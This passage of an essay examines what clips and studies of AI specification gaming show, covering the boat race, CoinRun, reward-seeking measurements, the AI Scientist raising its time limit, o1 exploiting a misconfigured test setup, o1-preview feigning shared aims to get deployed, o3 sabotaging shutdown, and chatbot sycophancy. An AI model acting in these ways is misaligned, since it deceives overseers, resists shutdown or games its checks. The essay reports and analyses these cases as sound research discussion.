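Some AI safety groups search for alarming examples. Palisade's *Misalignment Bounty* (2025) paid prizes of $250 to $1,000 for examples of AI agents misbehaving. This is a sensible way to find out what agents can do but, like the catalogues of clips, it reveals little about their typical behavior.

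How far a discovery should change anyone's mind depends on how much searching went into it. Suppose that one person thinks a model misbehaves in 1 run in 10, and another thinks it does so in 1 run in 1,000. A researcher runs the model once, and it misbehaves. That result was 100 times more likely on the first view than on the second, so it is strong evidence. Now suppose instead that the researcher runs the model 5,000 times and publishes only the most alarming run. The chance of finding at least one case is

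1 − 0.9⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 on the first view, and

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993 on the second.

Both people expected such a clip to turn up, so it should hardly move either of them.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion raised a similar worry. When an organisation deliberately looks for results that will persuade people, the participant wrote, nobody can blame the public for waiting for an independent replication, whether the message is that AI is dangerous or that cigarettes are safe. Another participant, who was more sympathetic to Palisade, conceded that if the chess study had come out the other way, Palisade and its allies would not have concluded that all was well. Their belief rested mainly on theory, so for them the study was closer to an illustration than to evidence.

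The sympathetic participant replied that people rarely respond to theory alone, and most do not think ahead about what much smarter systems would do, so those who are worried show them existing early signs. The participant suggested that such groups state their biases openly, and perhaps encourage groups without political goals to do the same research. The suggestion is sensible, but it leaves viewers to correct for how the clips were selected, and few people who see a ten-second clip will know who chose it or from how many.

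A Palisade researcher answered that a motive does not make research bad. People who suspected that cigarettes cause cancer wanted to show it, and the good researchers among them would also have reported negative results. But the researcher agreed that it matters how much a team searches before finding a result, and said the team had found models resisting shutdown on roughly the second thing it tried. In one version of that experiment, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown.

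Two outside researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, then added a sentence giving the shutdown instruction priority over all others, and the resistance disappeared. Palisade tried the same wording on other models, and it did not always work. These comparisons show much more about when the behaviour occurs than any single transcript could. Palisade wrote in its appeal that current behavioural research "mostly produces existence proofs" and explains less than Palisade would like about when and why models act as they do.

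### When the reward is right and the goal is wrong

The boat illustrates only one route to misalignment. In goal misgeneralization, a system pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though the training reward was correct. The usual example, which jbkjr and Langosco described in 2021, is an agent that played a platform game called CoinRun. It started at the left of each level and had to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which earned the reward. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still dodged enemies competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

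The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin. But in training, running right earned the same reward as going for the coin, so the rewards didn't favour either behaviour. The researchers also tracked the agent's internal estimate of future reward during a test run, and it rose far more as the agent approached the right-hand wall than when the coin was in view.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the system must still be capable of doing what its designers wanted, which rules out incompetence. One of their agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and was penalised repeatedly,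 although it could observe the penalties. It would have scored better by standing still, so competently pursuing the wrong goal can be worse than getting stuck.

The boat can't illustrate this kind of failure, because its reward was faulty and it scored highly in the game it had trained on. The CoinRun agent scored badly once the coin moved, and even the first premise of the five-part argument is false of it, since it did not optimize the reward its designers had given it.

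The remedies differ too. A better reward function might have fixed the boat's behavior, but CoinRun already had the right one and needed more varied training. One reader of the results estimated that moving the coin in 2 percent of training levels cut the failure to about a third. Viewers who know only the boat could easily conclude that a perfect reward function would solve alignment.

*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a harder, still hypothetical case involving two advanced AI systems. One does what its designers intend, while the other has a different goal but is smart enough to know that its designers would penalise it for acting on that goal. Both behave identically in training, so even rewarding only intended behaviour could produce either system, and a viewer could not tell which one a clip recorded during training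 showed.

### Is the boat really misaligned?

In a 2023 article in the journal *Synthese*, the philosopher Leonard Dung defended using the word "misalignment" for cases as simple as a boat that goes round in circles. Dung calls an AI system misaligned if it does not pursue the goals its designers want it to pursue. A system has a goal, in this sense, if describing it as having that goal helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. A weak chess program that loses to mediocre players is not misaligned, because it is still playing to win.

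Dung therefore has to show that the boat did not merely lack the ability to race, and gives two reasons. First, racing normally seems no harder than finding and timing the loop. Second, a less capable agent might never have found the loop and might have raced as intended, so the failure came from greater skill.

Dung concludes from the boat and from ChatGPT's false and offensive answers that misalignment is hard to predict and remedy, and sometimes hard to detect. Dung adds that it does not depend on one training method, and that some degree of it is the default result of machine learning. Dung also argues that the danger grows with systems that surpass people in important fields, because they would find subtler loopholes and people would struggle to check work they could not do themselves. A system with the wrong goal would also have reason to resist correction, or to behave well only until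 it was powerful enough to stop doing so.

Dung also considers reasons for optimism. Misaligned systems tend to be less useful, which weakens the incentive to deploy them, and some training methods may work better as systems become more capable. Dung concludes that if people build such systems in the coming decades, aligning them might be very difficult.

Classifying the boat as misaligned is convincing under Dung's definition. The agent beat the average human score, so random flailing cannot explain its path. The claim that it could have raced is weaker. Trial and error favours the loop, which earns points almost at once, even though racing is easier for people. Shah and colleagues count a system as capable of a task if people can tune it to do that task more quickly than they could train a system from scratch. To meet that standard, someone would have to reward the looping agent for finishing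 and see whether it learned to race sooner than a new agent did. Clark and Amodei reported no such test.

The clips give weaker support to conclusions about future systems. Two famous failures are a poor sample for concluding that misalignment is the default. The boat also doesn't support the claim that misalignment is hard to detect, since, as Dung accepts, anyone can see that it isn't racing. Dung imagines a different layout in which the highest-scoring route finishes the race, but slowly, and observers blame poor driving. This example explains hidden misalignment well, but because it is invented, it can't show that hidden misalignment is common.

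The boat has the goal of scoring points only in the thin sense that this description predicts where it will go. To resist shutdown, a system would have to anticipate it and act to prevent it, and the boat did neither. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* uses a stricter category, "misbehavior", which requires a model to deliberately pursue goals contrary to its developer's intentions and excludes bugs and capability failures. The boat is misaligned by Dung's definition but would probably not count as misbehaving by this one.

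Harm may not require intent, however. The Redwood Research blog post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much of the misalignment in current models to poor training incentives on tasks that are hard to check. Its author doubts that the models have coherent misaligned goals or commit deliberate sabotage, but expects the problem to be catastrophic if nobody solves it. This is an expert's forecast, and it needs the same support as any other claim about severe harm.

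### Does a trained system seek reward?

Clark's description of the boat as "willing" to burn implies that the boat wanted points. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, challenged this way of thinking in 2022, arguing that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and need not become what the trained system seeks.

Suppose people train a robot to tidy up by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen its routines for spotting and grabbing rubbish. The robot might later work out that it could press the button itself, but it would not necessarily have a motive to press it, because training had never strengthened any interest in the button.

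If Turner is right, the first premise needs rewording, because it was the training process that optimized the score, and the boat may just have learned a habit of circling. It would presumably have kept circling if someone had switched off the scoring after training. The clip therefore doesn't support predictions that a powerful AI will seize control of its own reward. It still shows that training can instil a habit nobody wanted, and such a habit could do harm in a more powerful system.

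Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. In a later essay, Turner wrote that models which "reward hack" almost always find unintended solutions to their tasks, such as writing the expected answers into a program, rather than pursuing the reward signal. This is disputed, and *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the same forum, cites Gwern Branwen's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Turner has also come to think reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, partly because language models already have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it.

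Researchers have begun to measure this. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, took versions of o3 from several stages of one training run. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain style of code, A, and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, that prefers the opposite style. For the other copy, the documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then calculated

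grader gap = (rate of style A when the grader prefers A) − (rate of style A when the other authority prefers A).

A model that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that ignored both would have a gap of zero. The gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones, while gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed small. In a separate test, a user asked a version of a model from late in training for a random odd number, but a stray note indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

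This is better evidence about what models seek than any clip, since the researchers changed a model's beliefs about the grader and measured the effect on its behaviour. It does not refute Turner, because the o3 versions had received no safety training and because Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim.

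They also distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model can hack its reward by skipping difficult tests out of a narrow habit, without reasoning about the grader. A reward-seeking model, meanwhile, can behave well while it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour. The absence of an embarrassing clip is therefore weak evidence that a model is aligned.

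## The objection that the clips show only an ordinary bug

Many programmers accept what the boat recording shows but see nothing in it to worry about. OpenAI rewarded the agent for points, and the agent went to the lagoon because it offered the most points. They argue that the program did what it was told, that anyone who understood the game and the training method could have predicted the result, and that people have no reason to change their minds over something they fully expected.

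The last step of this objection is correct. A result that both sides expected should hardly change either side's view, and the same is true of a clip picked from thousands of runs. So the objection depends on whether experts do expect such behaviour, and on whether their disagreement with the people who share clips is about how programs behave.

### Coding errors and misspecified objectives

Sceptics often say both that a clip shows "just a bug" and that the program "just did what it was told". These can't both be true if "bug" means a coding error, which makes a program depart from its specification, as when a payroll program subtracts overtime instead of adding it. A program with a misspecified objective follows its specification, but the specification is wrong.

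A programmer who suspects a coding error can compare the program's output with the specification and fix the code where the two differ. When the objective itself is misspecified, the output matches the specification, so somebody has to notice that the result is unwanted and then work out what the specification should have been.

The boat is a clear case of a misspecified objective, and OpenAI described it that way in 2016. Nobody has reported a malfunction in the game or the training software. If the boat had circled one target because a typo made that target worth 1,000 points instead of 10, the fault would have been a coding error, and a programmer could have corrected the number.

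Physics exploits often involve both a simulator bug and a flaw in the reward. When OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents pushed a ramp through a wall, the simulator failed to keep solid objects apart, which is clearly a bug. But nothing in the hiders' reward discouraged them from getting rid of the ramp. Better collision code would have stopped this, and a penalty for losing the ramp might have stopped it too. Box surfing is more like the boat example than it first appears, because the code that moved the seekers may have worked exactly as written, with nobody having considered a seeker on top of a box.

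Dharna and colleagues sort their anecdotes into flawed rewards and flawed environments, but call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy". They class the StarCraft agents that left the battlefield under flawed environments because the researchers responded by changing what happened at its edge. If the researchers had penalised the agents for leaving instead, the same behaviour would have been classed under flawed rewards. The distinction helps people choose a repair, but it plays no part in the agent's learning. Martin Riedmiller said of the tokamak controller that reinforcement learning exploits everything it can "without the notion of whether it's a bug or whether it's intended".

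An ordinary bug can still be dangerous. The fault in Robert Feldt's aircraft-braking simulator, which recorded enormous forces as zero, is among the purest coding errors in the popular stories and one of the few that could have killed someone.

### Do experts see it coming?

The experts who trained the boat did not expect the loop. OpenAI wrote afterwards that reinforcement learning can break in "surprising, counterintuitive ways". The loop seems obvious now partly because accounts of it start with the lagoon and the reappearing targets.

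Some loopholes stay hidden even in software that many researchers use. One task in the research version of the dungeon game NetHack is to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Earlier methods had often failed. In 2024 Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent with extra rewards based on a language model's judgments of progress, and it was scored as succeeding 40 percent of the time. Dharna and colleagues report that when the team examined the runs, it found that the agent had stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mould. This made its character hallucinate, so the monsters around it kept changing appearance. Often one of them eventually looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted it.

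The explanation is easy to follow, but earlier algorithms tested on the task had not found the trick, and whoever wrote the check had evidently not thought of it. Klissarov's team suspected that their agent found it because it explored the game more thoroughly.

Dharna and colleagues also say that most experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions. The sceptic is right that the general pattern is no surprise. But someone who has to make a system safe needs to know the particular loophole, which experts keep failing to predict.

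Hindsight can hide this failure. Suppose an expert, asked beforehand, would have given the boat a 20 percent chance of looping if proxies usually break down under training and 5 percent if they usually hold. Seeing the loop should then quadruple the expert's odds that proxies usually break down. An expert who sees the recording first and decides the loop was always obvious won't make that update.

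Someone who responds "Of course it did that" concedes the first three of the five premises in the argument for severe harm, including the claim that gaps between objectives and intentions are normal. The remaining dispute is whether the gaps persist in more capable systems and whether people would let such systems do serious damage.

### Why demonstrations fail with knowledgeable optimists

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, analysed this stalemate in December 2024. He argued that when a program does something that looks bad, a knowledgeable optimist can study the code and training data and reply that it was bound to happen. In one sense the optimist is always right, because algorithms only follow their code. But people who could not have predicted the behaviour will feel afterwards that they could have, so an optimist who was not worried before will see nothing surprising and stay unworried.

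Byrnes thought that people reject the case for extinction risk for different reasons. Some are wrong about how algorithms behave, and a demonstration may correct them. Others are too optimistic about how people or institutions will behave, and many have never put the pieces of the argument together. Byrnes suggested telling the unsurprised expert that the demonstration is meant for other people, who will learn something from it. Ideally, the speaker would support this with quotations from people whose claims the demonstration disproves.

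One commenter accepted the role of the optimist in this account, and said that no number of demonstrations amounting to "we told the AI to optimize a goal and it optimized the goal" would change their attitude. Byrnes answered that the two of them would do better to discuss people and institutions. The commenter replied that endless examples of people being dumb would not justify dumb laws, and objected to several specific proposals for regulating AI. But the commenter also wanted the range of respectable estimates for the probability of an AI catastrophe to be 2 to 20 percent, so they did not dismiss the danger. The exchange supports Byrnes's diagnosis, at least for this sceptic, who objected mostly to policy.

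Another commenter thought the failed demonstrations were too weak, arguing that someone who laughs at the idea of a gun will stop laughing when you shoot an apple out of their hand. Byrnes agreed that a stronger demonstration would persuade some people, but not someone who believes that nobody would be stupid enough to switch on a dangerous AI, or that managers and governments would prevent it. In his view, only a "demo" in which real people died could refute that belief.

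Byrnes's argument convincingly explains why clips fail, but a speaker could also use it to excuse a bad clip, since they can always say that an unimpressed expert was not the intended audience. The demand for real quotations guards against this, because the speaker must find somebody who held the belief that the clip disproves.

### The AI Scientist's time limit

The blogger Scott Alexander examined two newer cases in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (September 2024). One concerned a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the system as automating machine-learning research from start to finish. It proposes ideas, edits code to test them, runs the experiments and writes papers. Its developers gave each experiment a time limit. When some experiments ran over, the system tried to change the limit instead of making its code faster.

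People online told this as the story of an AI that "went rogue" and removed its own restrictions. Jimmy Koppel, the only person Alexander found who had looked into it in depth, was unimpressed. The AI Scientist makes its changes through Aider, a coding assistant that shows a language model an error and asks for a fix. Koppel wrote that if the model was told the error was a time-out, it would naturally answer, "Certainly, I'll remove the timeout".

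The design described by Lu and colleagues fits this explanation. Their system sends any error or time-out back to Aider "to fix the code" and tries again up to four times. The system's own notes fit too: after a run had timed out at 7,200 seconds, it listed increasing the limit as one way to address the problem. Alexander and Koppel both speak of removing the limit, but Dharna and colleagues show an edit that raised it from two hours to four. (Two of them, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, also helped to build the system, so theirs is not an independent account.)

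The system may not have bypassed any real barrier. One person who read the released code noticed that a separate program enforces the time limit from outside the experiment. The edited lines looked more like timing code inside the experiment, which the system was free to change. This is uncertain because the published screenshots match nothing in the released logs and seem to come from an earlier version.

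The best support for Koppel comes from a less famous incident, in which Lu and colleagues forgot to create a folder for the results in one set of experiments. In every run that produced a paper, the model detected the error and fixed it, which they listed among the pleasant surprises. The model probably repaired the folder and extended the deadline through the same process, changing whatever stopped the code from finishing without distinguishing the researchers' mistakes from limits they wanted to keep.

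### The broken security test

Alexander's other case comes from OpenAI's *o1 system card*, a safety report on a language model trained to reason at length before it answers. In one test, the model had to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The target failed to start because of a fault in OpenAI's test setup. While looking for the target, the model found that another part of the setup was misconfigured. It briefly tried to repair the target, then got the text through the misconfigured part instead.

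OpenAI called this "benign" and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from models. It also wrote that this reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and access. Alexander was again unimpressed, since OpenAI had told a model to hack and forgotten to exempt its own equipment. "Computers do what you tell them, not what you want", Alexander wrote, adding that everyone has always known this.

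The target's failure to start and the misconfigured part were both ordinary bugs. They explain why the model needed another route and why one was available, but not why it kept going until it found one. OpenAI reported that better reasoning had contributed to more reward hacking than in its earlier model GPT-4o. It also reported, though few people have retold this, that most of the o1 models' solutions to professional-level hacking challenges used shortcuts the organisers had not foreseen. There were few such solutions (o1-preview completed 2.5 percent of these challenges), but the organisers were specialists in finding loopholes.

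### Why nothing seems scary afterwards

Alexander compared these reactions with the history of tests for machine intelligence. People once said that a machine would have to be intelligent to hold a conversation or play champion chess. Machines then did both, using methods that looked unintelligent up close, such as brute-force search. Alexander saw the same pattern with danger. In 2010 it was easy to say that a dangerous AI would lie to its users, do things its creators did not want, and edit its own code or hack its way out of a test. By 2024 AI systems had done all of these in some form, and each case was boring once somebody had explained it.

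Alexander concluded that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". He imagined a future in which everyone knows that AIs try to escape from their computers and treats this as a routine matter for cybersecurity staff. He could not say that the boredom was mistaken, because many of the explanations are correct. But the boredom makes it hard to agree in advance on a warning sign that would make people stop.

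In the forum thread *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, one participant offered the extended time limit as an example of "instrumental convergence". Another replied that the term can mean doing obvious things that help with the task at hand, as here, but often suggests a system that secretly plans to seize control of the universe. A clip of the first kind of behaviour can't establish the second, though a sceptic who explains the clip hasn't shown that later systems' behaviour will stay within the task.

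### When an explanation removes the concern

Some explanations do settle the matter by showing that the alarming event did not happen. If the AI Scientist edited only the timing code inside its own experiment, for example, it never got past a limit. Others tie the behaviour to one piece of software. Karl Sims's jumping creatures launched themselves by triggering a bug in the collision code, so there is no reason to expect the same leap in other software.

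Koppel's explanation, by contrast, implies that any coding tool that receives a limit as an error and can edit that limit will sometimes raise it. Many coding tools work by fixing errors in a loop, so anyone who accepts the explanation should expect more such cases. It rejects the idea that the system wanted resources, but the practical problem remains. The same is largely true of o1. Its search for an easier way to finish the task broadly resembles the cheating that led to the Hugging Face break-in, which was clearly harmful.

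One useful test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict how the next system will behave. The fact that a program followed its code gives no basis for such a prediction. Byrnes noted that any algorithm, examined closely enough, mechanically carries out one step after another, and that the same is true of human brains.

### What would surprise an expert

To surprise an expert, a clip has to contradict something the expert would have predicted, and the safest way to establish that is to ask for a prediction before showing the clip. Dharna and colleagues recount an example from outside AI safety. The physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design experiments with entangled photons and assumed that the equipment it could use allowed at most nine dimensions of entanglement, but the program found a design with ten. It took days of discussion to work out that it had rediscovered a technique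 from the early 1990s. The result was still important once it was fully explained, because it exceeded a definite limit that Krenn had expected.

The commenter who was unmoved by goal-following programs did name things that would count, including a relentless goal-maximizing agent arising from training a model only to predict text. The commenter thought this had practically no chance of happening. More generally, a sceptic who says that systems only do what people tell them to do should be surprised by harmful behaviour that nobody requested or rewarded.

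Many existing demonstrations don't meet that standard. In tests described in OpenAI's report, the evaluation group Apollo Research strongly nudged o1-preview to pursue a goal, then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. The model sometimes pretended to share the developers' aim so that they would deploy it. Apollo had not told it to deceive anyone, which makes the result more interesting than the boat's loop. But one critic objected that the model was still serving a goal people had given it. The result would be much harder to dismiss if the model had behaved this way without the nudge.

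Even that might not move a sceptic who trusts developers to take sensible precautions. Besides the edited time limit, the AI Scientist case provides evidence about whether they do. Lu and colleagues let the system write and run code with "minimal direct sandboxing", meaning few barriers between that code and the rest of the computer. One run kept relaunching itself until a person had to step in, and another filled nearly a terabyte of storage. Lu and colleagues recommended strict sandboxing for anyone using the system. A later paper on it, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), repeats the recommendation but describes the current implementation as having minimal direct sandboxing.

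## Whether the loopholes can simply be patched

Sceptics who accept that the boat's objective was wrong often add that somebody could just have corrected it. They are right about the boat, because a designer who has watched it circle the lagoon can close the loophole with one change to the scoring. A change that removes one known loophole is called a patch, and some patches work much better than others.

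One possible patch is a bonus for finishing. In the invented race from earlier, a clean run earns 300 points and the loop earns 3 points a second for as long as the game lasts, so in a game of *T* seconds the bonus must exceed 3*T* − 300 for finishing to score higher. That threshold is 60 points for a 120-second game and 1,500 for a 600-second game. A designer who tested short games and chose a bonus of 100 could see the loop return if someone later made the games longer.

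A bonus that makes a clean race worth more than the loop may still fail in training. Suppose the bonus is 100, so a clean race earns 400 points. A half-trained agent might complete only half its races and collect 150 points in each of the others. Racing would earn it an average of (400 + 150) ÷ 2 = 275 points, well below the 360 that the loop earns in 120 seconds, so training would push it towards the lagoon. At that success rate, the bonus would have to exceed 270 for racing to earn more than the loop.

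Awarding points for each target only once is a much better patch. The three targets in the lagoon are then worth 30 points in total, however long the boat stays there, and the boat can earn 300 only by covering the course. It could still hit all 30 targets and stop short of the finish line, but any bonus for finishing, however small, now makes finishing the best plan if there is time.

This patch is easier to design because the recording shows exactly what went wrong and everybody agrees on what it means to finish a race. Patching gets much harder when nobody has seen the loophole or nobody can express the goal as a score.

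### Experts who wrote the wrong reward

Even people with training in the subject miss loopholes in very small problems. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people an hour each to train an agent in a simple grid game. They called the participants experts, though 17 were PhD students and 7 were advanced undergraduates.

The grid has food in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and it can eat only when not thirsty. The aim is to be fed for as many of the game's 200 steps as possible. Participants wrote the reward function by choosing a number for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

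Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout of the grid, something other than the intended behaviour scored highest. Twenty-five worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners. At least 11 participants therefore wrote a reward function that would have passed a test in the easy layout and failed in the hard one.

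One participant gave the agent −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. These values look sensible as a ranking of the states, but an agent adds up its rewards over time. It could get 0.3 at every step by staying at the water, so its best plan was to drink there for the whole game. This is the same problem as the boat in the lagoon, in a world with only 16 squares. Another participant described the problem aloud, saying that the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water" than look for food. That participant's own reward function still gave 0.5 a step for being hungry but not thirsty, and it failed when the food was far away.

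A reward function that works can also stop working when the training method changes. One participant's reward function produced 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 games with one standard learning algorithm, but 107 with a different algorithm. Booth and colleagues also found that, of 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had passed over a version that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

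The study covers one toy game and gave participants only an hour, so its percentages should not be applied to professional teams. It also gives some support to patching, because a reward of one point for every step without hunger would have encoded the task correctly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 29 of the 30 participants added other rewards, usually to help the agent learn. When the aim can serve as the score and the agent can learn from it, designers should use it.

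### When nobody can write the aim down

Many goals can't be written as a score. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the example of writing a reward function for a self-driving car, and concludes that proxies for complex tasks are nearly always wrong in some respect. OpenAI's 2016 post on the boat suggested three ways around this. One was to have the agent copy people, but people can't demonstrate some tasks, such as moving a robot with many joints and a body very different from their own. Another, which became the most important of the three, was to have people judge the agent's behaviour.

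Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this practical. Their method shows a person two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and asks which is better. A second program, the reward predictor, learns to assign rewards that explain the answers. If the predicted rewards add up to *R*₁ over the first clip and *R*₂ over the second, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

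e^*R*₁ ÷ (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂).

With totals of 2 and 1, for example, the chance is about 73 percent. Training adjusts the predictor whenever people's choices differ from these predictions. Meanwhile, the agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the predicted reward instead of a game score.

With this method, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons that a person made in less than an hour. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip by hand, and the resulting backflip was less elegant. People could easily judge a good backflip even though they struggled to define one.

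The same project produced one of the best-known clips of specification gaming. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it held its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle, so the people judging the clips approved. The researchers patched this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help the judges estimate depth. The task had no written score, so the loophole came from the limits of what the judges could see.

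The reward predictor can have loopholes too, as OpenAI warned in 2016. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons throughout training stopped the agent from exploiting the predictor's weaknesses, so the patching has to continue while the agent learns. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) lists several cases of agents exploiting such weaknesses. In three Atari games, agents trained against a predictor that no longer received new comparisons ended up with high predicted scores and low real ones. In the table-tennis game Pong, an agent kept hitting the ball back and forth instead of winning the point.

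When companies later used human feedback to train chatbots, a similar fault appeared as flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, attribute this to the difficulty of judging answers. If raters can't easily tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one, their ratings reward pleasing answers too much.

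Flattery was well documented by 2023 and has persisted since. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of its release because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. In March 2026 Wang and Huang wrote that researchers were still documenting sycophancy in state-of-the-art systems, along with answers padded to look thorough.

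### Is any proxy safe to optimize?

These cases leave open the possibility that a more careful designer could find a proxy with no loopholes at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examined this mathematically. They call a proxy unhackable if improving the proxy score can never make the true result worse. Write *J*₁(π) for the average true reward that an agent earns by following the policy π, and *J*₂(π) for its average proxy reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

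*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

In words, the proxy ranks π above π′ although π is really worse.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the robot scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the other two, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot follows a fixed plan for which rooms to clean. The omitted room is never worth more than a room the proxy counts, so at worst the proxy fails to register an improvement.

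This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic on a random half of all days. The first earns 1 point a day by either measure. The second averages 1.5 points a day by the owner's measure but 0.5 by the proxy, so the proxy ranks the two in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may choose any stochastic policy, meaning one that picks actions with any probabilities, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically. (The paper's abstract mentions only the first exception.) An agent learns nothing from a constant reward, and a proxy that ranks every policy correctly is as good as the true reward. Any other proxy has a loophole somewhere. This is still true if we consider only policies that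 score nearly as well as possible on the proxy.

The result is more encouraging when the agent has only a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues state that a useful unhackable proxy then always exists, even if it isn't a perfect copy of the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this theorem because the theorem fails in some cases, such as when the list has only two policies. A non-constant proxy then either ranks the two correctly, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, or reverses them. The 2026 paper also proves a similar impossibility for agents that exploit errors in a model of the world, as the simulated robots did, but it has no corresponding positive result for finite lists.

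The theorem proves that a pair of wrongly ranked policies exists, but training may never lead from one to the other. A reward for clean dishes is hackable by this definition because a dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change and get no credit for it, but this is not a practical concern. The definition also counts a tiny loss as a failure. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice, with some care. The theorem does imply that no number of patches will make a simplified reward safe under unlimited optimization.

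A looser definition of hacking allows better guarantees. *Correlated Proxies* starts from a reference policy, such as the way people already do a task, under which the proxy and the true reward tend to rise together. It counts a policy as hacking if it has the highest proxy score but earns less true reward than the reference policy. In the boat race, more points probably go with better racing among people who drive the course, but the highest-scoring agent doesn't finish, so it does worse than an ordinary player. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses human feedback to correct a hand-written reward and proves, under its assumptions, that the repaired reward is not hackable in this sense. Many engineers would accept this guarantee that the optimized policy does no worse than the reference policy.

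### Why unmeasured work suffers

Wang and Huang make a stronger claim than Skalse and colleagues, describing reward hacking as an equilibrium, the stable result of the agent's incentives, and "not a correctable bug". Their model comes from the economics of employment, where Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure.

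In the model, an AI system divides a limited amount of effort among several kinds of quality, and its evaluators measure only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation, as opposed to the designers' real aims, drives the system's behaviour. If the designers value some kind of quality at *w* and the evaluation rewards it at *r*, the system behaves as if its value were

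λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* for measured quality, and

(1 − λ)*w* for unmeasured quality.

Since λ is above zero, unmeasured quality counts for less than it should, and the system puts too little effort into it.

The size of the loss depends on λ. Suppose an assistant has 100 units of effort to divide between clear writing, which its evaluators measure, and checking facts, which they don't. The designers value both equally, the evaluation weights writing correctly, and quality rises with the square root of effort. The ideal split is 50/50. If λ is 0.5, the assistant puts 80 units into writing and 20 into checking facts, and total quality falls by about 5 percent. If λ is 0.9, it puts about 99 units into writing and 1 into checking facts, and quality falls by about 23 percent. Some loss is inevitable in both cases under this model, but a user might not notice the first and would be badly served by the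 second.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as systems get more tools, because evaluators must also check how the tools work together. If each tool and each pair of tools needs one check, 10 tools require 55 checks and 100 tools require 5,050. A team that runs five checks per tool would cover 91 percent of the checks for 10 tools but only 10 percent of those for 100. To keep up, its evaluation budget would have to grow with the square of the number of tools, which Wang and Huang consider unsustainable.

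The mathematics is sound for the simple case above, but the conclusion depends on what counts as reward hacking. An assistant that skimps on unmeasured work is doing a mediocre job, and most people would not group that with the burning boat. The mathematical model doesn't specify how valuable the unchecked combinations are, and most of them may hardly matter. It also fails where evaluation covers everything that matters, which Wang and Huang think possible in formal verification, where software checks a proof of correctness. They observe that developers' fixes tend to push gaming into places nobody monitors, but don't measure how often this happens.

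### A patch that holds for a weak agent

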